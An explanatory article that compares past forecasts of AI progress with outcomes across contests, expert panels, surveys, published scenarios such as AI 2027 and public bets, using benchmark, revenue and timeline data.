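In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. The forecasters predicted the best scores that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system. After the first year the results were:

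| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters expected accuracy on MATH to pass 50% in 2025, about three years later than it did. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their 90% intervals. They slightly overestimated progress on altered images.

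The prizes were small, at roughly $20 per person per question, and luck played some part. The 50.3% score came out on the day of the deadline, and a day's delay would have made the forecasters look much better. But Steinhardt had found even Hypermind's forecasts surprisingly high, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have gone lower still, though he had no recorded forecasts from them to check this. If he was right, the contest's consensus was a minority view in the wider field, and it was more accurate than the field's view but still much too low.

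Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score rose to 69.6% and the best MMLU score to 86.4%. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so progress was slightly slower than his median forecast on MATH and slightly faster on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range they had predicted.

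That MMLU miss is a clear case of a dissenter with a good reason. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly called this too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. The Hypermind forecasters had another month to revise and could have read his post, but their final forecast was still far too low.

He also checked whether his reasoning had been right. Before the outcome, he had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, with a rough size for each. Most of the gains seemed to come from sources he had listed, though he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. His breakdown of the gains is partly guesswork, since the developer published few details. Still, explaining a prediction this way gives readers several claims to check instead of one, which helps when few forecasts have resolved.

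Some relevant information never reached the forecasters, and no averaging rule can recover a forecast that someone feels bound to withhold. One participant in the Hypermind contest wrote afterwards that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result, which set the record of 86.4%, many months before the public did. Other readers argued over whether someone in that position should forecast anyway, and one replied that doing so would betray the company that had shared the secret.

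### What the Metaculus crowd got wrong

Forecasters have made different errors on measures of AI progress other than benchmarks. Between December 2018 and December 2019, an early contest by Metaculus and the AI Index collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the crowd on the questions resolved by then, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. That average doesn't show whether the crowd expected too much progress or too little.

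A later tournament, funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is more informative. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. Across all 69, the crowd had no detectable bias towards fast or slow progress. But it underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

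A dissenter who expected faster growth than the crowd did in everything about AI would therefore have scored better than the crowd on the benchmark questions and worse on many of the others. Prieto doubts that all the other measures are informative about AI. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, so the results could reflect little of the revenue and investment that followed.

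When the crowd overestimated progress, it was also overconfident. If a forecast is well calibrated, about a fifth of the outcomes below its median should also fall below its 10th percentile (10% out of 50%). Prieto found that more than half did. On those questions, the sceptics in the crowd's lower tail had information that the aggregate underweighted.

About 70% of the crowd's forecasts beat a flat distribution, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. On a scale where a flat distribution scores zero, the crowd averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus's numerical questions. Prieto couldn't tell whether the AI questions were harder or forecasters had worked on them less carefully. Scores were no better on questions with more forecasters, which suggests that the extra people mostly repeated what others had already contributed.

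### Superforecasters against domain experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared superforecasters' and domain experts' forecasts on the same questions. Each group made up about half of the 169 participants. The questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other threats, over periods from a few years to the end of the century.

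According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, and the members argued and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they also rewarded written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A well-informed minority therefore had four months and a financial motive to persuade everyone else.

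By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that came about:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
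| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the one reached. Outcomes given a 25% chance by a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still happen about a quarter of the time, and the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly wrong. But progress was faster than both groups expected in all four cases, which does count against them. The superforecasters' figures for MMLU and the olympiad would look poor even on their own.

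If the four outcomes were independent, they would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If one surprise about language models explains them all, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

Steinhardt had already ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters in 2023, using a less direct method. The outcomes for 2024 were still unknown, so he looked at how likely the Metaculus crowd, which had a year of extra news, thought scores were to exceed each group's 95th percentile. A well-calibrated group should expect this 5% of the time. Metaculus gave probabilities of 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the experts. Both groups seemed too confident that progress would be slow, especially the superforecasters. At the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 had been a score of only 55%.

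Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have helped a reader who relied on the superforecasters only slightly. On the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% average to about 5.5%, which is still far too low for something that happened. The experts' higher forecast was in the right direction, but a reader would have needed to go well beyond it to be prepared for the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) finds that the experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are counted, with superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82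 standard deviations below the median participant.

The climate questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI didn't carry over:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

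In 2022 the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on these two climate technologies, as they had on AI, but this time they were further from the truth. They were mostly different experts, since the Institute assessed people within their own fields. The AI result is therefore weaker evidence of special insight than it looks. It could partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field, an expectation that happened to be right for AI.

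Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. The Institute attributes the formulas' success to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that move slowly. A no-change forecast would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, so the overall result isn't a reason to use one there.

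The participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, which puts it ahead of roughly 84% of individuals if scores follow a bell curve. It probably beat the no-change formula but not the trend. This accuracy is a strong reason to start from the median when nothing else is known. But on AI, most participants erred in the same direction, which a median can't correct.

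Accuracy on the resolved questions was also almost unrelated to participants' estimates of the long-run risks, so these results do not support either side in that dispute. One question for 2030 may separate the groups further. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

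### A crowd that expected fast progress

If most forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, a crowd that expects advanced AI much sooner might do better. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast AI developments in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through posts on X and the site's newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, generally five years or less.

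Half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nine in ten expected it by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results such as human extinction. By the standards of the expert panels this was a radical minority, and its forecasts for 2025 turned out as follows:

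| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human reference solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software faults to fix | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
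| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark medians were far more accurate than Hypermind's first forecasts for MATH. The intervals were also about right, containing the outcome 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, against a target of 80%. But fewer than two in five respondents gave usable intervals, and the OSWorld figure may predate a late correction that raised the outcome from 66.3%.

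Part of the success on FrontierMath was luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high. These errors offset each other, so the median of all the forecasts was nearly exact.

The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Many said that AI company revenue would double or triple in a year, in line with earlier trends. Tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion from a corrected starting point of $6.4 billion, but it grew to about 4.8 times that starting point. The respondents also expected far more public concern about technology than there was.

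The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. The median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Many respondents had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new weapons threat, but they underestimated the chance that a model would give enough help to people with only basic training, which would also raise the rating.

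The survey shows that people who expect advanced AI very early can make sensible forecasts for the next year. A reader who dismissed their benchmark forecasts because of their views on 2030 would have missed useful estimates. The survey can't show that this group forecast better than the mainstream, because nobody asked a panel with more ordinary timelines the same questions.

### Whether the boldest respondents did best

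Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did not score higher on average than those who expected it later, as they might have if early dates had given the crowd an advantage. Epoch AI compared the two groups on the benchmark questions and found a mean score of −0.014 for the early group and +0.059 for the later group. Higher is better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The medians were also close, at +0.023 and +0.088.

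This group's outlook was extreme by outside standards, and it forecast benchmarks well, but its bolder half did no better than its more cautious half. Expecting human-level AI early is also different from expecting high benchmark scores. Forecasters who expected it early did tend to predict higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. But someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks miss much of what work requires. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, and Epoch AI gives his disagreement with Lifland as an example of this difference.

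Simple arithmetic shows which dissenters were right on each question. A forecaster beats the median when their forecast is closer to the outcome. If m is the median and o the outcome, that requires a forecast between m and 2o − m:

| Question | Forecasts that beat the median |
|---|---|
| Cybench | anything above 62% |
| OSWorld | 60% to 85% |
| Revenue | $16 billion to $44.8 billion |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% to 88% |
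| Public concern | anything below 2% |
| RE-Bench | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| FrontierMath | 40% to 41.4% |

Dissenters who expected faster change did better on Cybench and, unless they overshot, on OSWorld and revenue. Those who expected less did better on SWE-Bench Verified and public concern. Almost any substantial dissent made forecasts worse on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. A person who leaned the same way on every question would have done better on some and worse on others, which is consistent with the two halves not differing.

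The best-placed respondents seem to have forecast higher than the crowd on some questions and lower on others. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that three of the group's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 respondents. Compared with other respondents, they did particularly well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than expected. All three did worst where they expected too much progress, Vollmer on SWE-Bench Verified and Larsen and Kokotajlo on RE-Bench.

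All three finished in the top tenth, so a group known for its early dates had members who could forecast the coming year well. The evidence is modest, though, because the list includes staff only if they had agreed to share their names. Their colleague Eli Lifland also decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own entry anonymous. The ranks also come from only one year and a handful of related questions. People known for forecasting skill did well too. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th.

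### Disagreement within the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, asks a broader range of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts on the panel, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. For many numerical questions, each person gives a middle estimate, a low value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

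These answers make it possible to divide the total spread of the experts' forecasts into two parts. One is the uncertainty that each expert admits, and the other is the disagreement between experts. In terms of variance,

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts.

Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. If a typical expert's own standard deviation on a question were 10 points, the total variance would be 100 / 0.49, or about 204, and the total standard deviation would be about 14.3 points. A reader who saw only the median would learn nothing about this spread, and one who saw only a typical expert's range would underestimate it by about 30%.

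The experts disagreed widely on some important questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists did not differ systematically in their forecasts, so weighting the panel by profession would do little to settle such disagreements.

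To show that they know something, the outlying experts would have to be closer to the truth when questions resolve. The spread of forecasts alone doesn't show this, and early results are available for only a few questions.

The clearest example is LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says the question must now resolve at 33% or higher. AI had therefore matched or passed the central 2030 forecasts of at least half the experts almost immediately.

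Forecasters in the upper tail were closer to the result. If 33% had remained the best score for 2026, anyone who forecast between 14% and 52% would have been closer than the median expert, and a higher final score would widen that range. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, which looked much more reasonable after the result than it had in the survey.

But the test has only 15 problems, so a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. One reader of the Institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of the 15. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. By that count, AI systems as a whole had moved from 3 solved problems to 5, a smaller change than one model's move from 1 to 5.

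In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the best model's 80% time horizon at the end of the year, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

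That result exceeded only the public's median forecast. But it already made up most of the increase that the experts and superforecasters had expected over eight months, so those who had forecast larger increases were in a better position.

FrontierMath results suggest the same tendency. The median expert in LEAP's first surveys expected a best score of 75% on the benchmark's main tiers by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. By the end of 2025, the best score in the AI Digest survey was 40.7%, up from 2% about a year earlier. Reaching 75% by 2030 would require a gain of about 34 points in five years, less than the roughly 39 points gained in the past year. Gains do slow as scores approach 100%, but the recent trend favored the experts who expected 90% or more.

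On all three questions, the early evidence favoured panelists who expected faster progress. But all three depend on the same progress in reasoning and coding, so someone who always forecasts high would have looked accurate on each. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the LiveCodeBench Pro result, it said it looked forward to identifying the panelists who had been most accurate on such questions and seeing what they believed about other topics. That comparison could distinguish informed dissenters from people who always forecast high, if it includes questions on which progress turned out to be slow.

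Forecasts for 2026 will add another year of evidence. A new survey by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which closed in January, covers benchmarks, company revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's predictions from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for METR's 50% time horizon looked clearly too low. The author also thought at first that AI had disproved a prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found on review that this was less clear. One person's early self-assessment is weak evidence, particularly because surprising successes prompt a review sooner than a lack of progress does.

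### Biosecurity experts and a virology threshold

Forecasts that underestimated AI progress have also affected estimates of risk. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how AI might change the chance of a human-caused epidemic. They judged that recent AI capabilities could multiply the risk by two to five. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach an important threshold in virology until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

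This error mattered more than a wrong forecast of a benchmark score, because the panel's estimate of danger depended on what AI could do. An expert who believed the capability was five years away could reason correctly from that outdated belief and give a low figure for current risk. Correcting the belief would change the estimate even if the expert's views on biology stayed the same.

The panel also shows that the relevant expertise can be split between groups. Biosecurity specialists know what an attacker would need, but not necessarily how quickly language models are improving at laboratory questions. A dissenter who had recently tested the models could have corrected the panel's date while knowing much less about epidemics than its members.

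## Published scenarios and public bets by individual forecasters

Several of the best-known minority forecasts about AI come from individuals or small groups who publish detailed scenarios or make public bets. They sign and date their claims and usually explain them, so outsiders can check the reasoning as well as the result. But they choose which claims to make and often grade the outcomes themselves, and people remember their hits better than their misses.

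### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows, month by month, a fictional company that automates programming by early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up AI research. The group has compared these figures with actual outcomes twice.

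AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each prediction into a pace relative to the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. For example, if the scenario reaches some level after 12 months and real progress takes 16 months, the pace is 12/16, or 75%. The group puts the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%.

The group then lengthens the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. In the original, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

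Some measures ran well behind the scenario and others slightly ahead:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-Bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

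The group's clearest miss was its prediction for the software benchmark. The best score was 72% when the group made the prediction, and it rose by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points.

The 65% also depends on how the group weighted the measures. Seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The group averaged by category instead, because it is more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how fast computing power will grow. That choice lowered its own grade, which is some reassurance that it graded itself honestly.

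The group reports two grades for its forecast of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress ran at 104% of the pace in a central version of its model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the chart published with the scenario. The chart contained an error, but it is what readers saw in 2025, so 66% is the fairer grade for the public forecast.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for the speed-up (or "uplift") that AI gives to AI research. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mainly from a change in their estimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project later explained that they wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly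 with AI tools.

A wrong starting point can produce such a low grade even if uplift grows as much as predicted. In a hypothetical example, the scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, while actual uplift rises from 1.05 to 1.35. Both rise by 0.3, but measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3, actual uplift has risen by only 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%. The newsletter's author accepted this explanation and corrected the article. Overestimating the starting point was still a forecasting error, though, because AI was further from automating research than the group had thought.

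In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method, and used 75% for its own forecasts. It dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark ones for mid-2025, which may explain part of the increase. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but a fair score for the original forecast would include every prediction in it.

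The scenario's largest error in the August grading was its forecast that public concern about AI would rise, which it had not done in the survey the group had chosen. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and that the leading American company would protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff, but neither seems to have happened. Its predicted gap of about six months between the best Chinese and American models was close to a later estimate of seven months.

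A reader of the newsletter Second Thoughts made the more basic objection that AI 2027 contains two stories. In the first, familiar trends continue until early 2027. In the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions in the first story do little to support the second, because many people who reject the second would have made similar predictions for 2025. The newsletter's article had said that people who expect an explosive takeoff would make much the same predictions as those who don't until AI became extremely capable. Lifland replied to the article that evidence separating the two views should appear before then, but that people will have to look for it carefully.

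Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some evidence for the slower view. It uses internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that the company's systems complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark results would imply. Naam attributes the difference to benchmark design, which favours tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the result may not hold for every leading company.

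### The authors' own dates

By the time AI 2027 came out, its scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group worked on the scenario. The most likely year often comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the article suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Its authors may therefore have been well calibrated even if the scenario is wrong and the intelligence explosion doesn't happen in 2027.

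Kokotajlo's own dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again:

| When he gave the forecast | Milestone | His median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |

In April 2026 he changed his mind, partly because of new data and partly because of his judgement of one model. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder. It would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, instead of three. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

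The three authors' August forecasts also differ widely. Lifland and colleagues give Halstead's median as January 2029 and Lifland's as January 2030. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Someone who cites "the AI 2027 forecast" could therefore mean the scenario or any of several quite different distributions.

In November 2026 METR published an investigation inside Anthropic, which estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which would be five months ahead of AI 2027. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up that large by November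 was less than 4%.

If METR is right, a group known for expecting fast progress underestimated it. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, the group still ranked uplift among the measures furthest behind the scenario, but three months later it put the effect of AI on research ahead of the scenario. AI progress may have accelerated, but the reversal also shows that the earlier uplift grades were weak, because nobody outside the companies could measure uplift well.

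Outsiders still can't check METR's estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

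Some people who already expected fast progress think the group has now gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says people who changed their minds sharply after the report should have done so months earlier.

### Two older scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Admirers credit it with foreseeing heavy investment in language-model products that often didn't quite work, elaborate systems built around the models, and long arguments about whether the models understood anything. Some of its other predictions failed. Kokotajlo has acknowledged, for example, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

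The 2021 scenario was a minority view among the public, but perhaps not among insiders. Kokotajlo recalls people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him at the time that it seemed about right. He describes his method as paying attention to the right subject before most people do and then making fairly simple extrapolations. Such a forecaster can add a lot of information to a general consensus, but less once others follow the same trends. Kokotajlo considers AI 2027 the harder forecast because it required predicting what happens when AI begins to improve itself, while the 2021 scenario mostly continued ordinary trends.

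Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected the effective computing power behind the best models to grow about tenfold a year, with more computing and better algorithms each contributing about a threefold increase. Nathan Delisle audited this growth rate a year later and found it roughly supported. Investment in data centres has since exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections.

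His clearest miss was his forecast that freely downloadable models would fall far behind as American companies kept their methods secret. In mid-2026, the best downloadable models were only months behind the leading proprietary systems. A reader who thinks he meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary could still count the forecast as correct.

How well a forecast scores also depends on when it is graded. In March 2026 Jamie Harris found AI revenue well short of the roughly $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched, but revenue has grown quickly since then. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 is still unresolved. So far the evidence mostly supports his reading of trends in spending and computing power, which many people who doubt his conclusion also accept.

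### Olympiad gold at 16% and 8%

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, have long disagreed about whether AI progress will be gradual or come in sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term event on which their forecasts differed, and chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records their probabilities as "Paul at <8%, Eliezer at >16%". These are the chances they gave that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold under the contest's time limits.

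The two men worded their forecasts slightly differently. Yudkowsky gave ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's wording appears on a prediction market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the four contests, then wrote "Maybe I'll go 8%" for a gold medal. In 2025 he said he hoped to settle the matter by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, since "by the end of 2025" would have allowed another five months.

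The difference did not matter, because the results came from the July 2025 contest itself. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reported OpenAI's announcement that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Google's result followed two days later. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth, according to Willison (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

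If the forecasts were exactly 16% and 8%, the outcome favours Yudkowsky by 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1. Someone who began with even odds on whose view of AI was better should now give Yudkowsky a 2/3 chance. Someone who began at 10 to 1 in favour of Christiano should still favour him by 5 to 1. The recorded inequalities mean that the true ratio is at least 2 to 1, but they don't determine its exact value. Because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, the absence of one would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or 1.1 to 1, at forecasts of 16% and 8%.

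Christiano had agreed in advance that a win would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is the same 2:1 ratio. He had also said that a gold medal might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That change would roughly double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he treated a gold medal as equally strong evidence for earlier AI.

The outcome counts more heavily against groups that gave lower probabilities. It favours Yudkowsky's forecast over the superforecasters' 2022 figure of 2.3% by about 7 to 1. Christiano's other forecast did better, because both systems failed to solve the sixth problem, which was usually the hardest under his rules.

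### Forecasts of slow progress

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has also made predictions with deadlines. He has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten demanding tasks that range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-level discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, so the bet is still open.

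*2025 in AI predictions* records a related prediction by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Even if everyone agrees that he was right, this is weak evidence for his view, because Brundage had allowed two more years for eight tasks and could easily have expected four or fewer by the end of 2025 himself. If Brundage gave that outcome 80% and Marcus gave it 95%, it would favour Marcus by less than 1.2 to 1. The tasks also require judgement about quality, so the two men could disagree about whether a system had passed.

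The same list includes clearly failed predictions by people who expected very fast progress. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in the following year is graded mostly false. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems as competently as he could, and his company did not have one by that date.

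Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and none did. That outcome favours a sceptic who gave 5% over McLau by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. This is slightly stronger evidence than the olympiad result, which favours Yudkowsky's 16% over a forecast of 8% by 2 to 1, but it has attracted far less attention.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, held a minority view within that project. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as AI 2027 predicted, which implies about a third of the scenario's pace. Progress measured in 2026 has so far been much closer to the scenario, at 65% to 90% of its pace. The comparison is loose because FutureSearch could have agreed with the scenario about benchmarks and revenue while expecting the last steps to superhuman coding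 to be slow.

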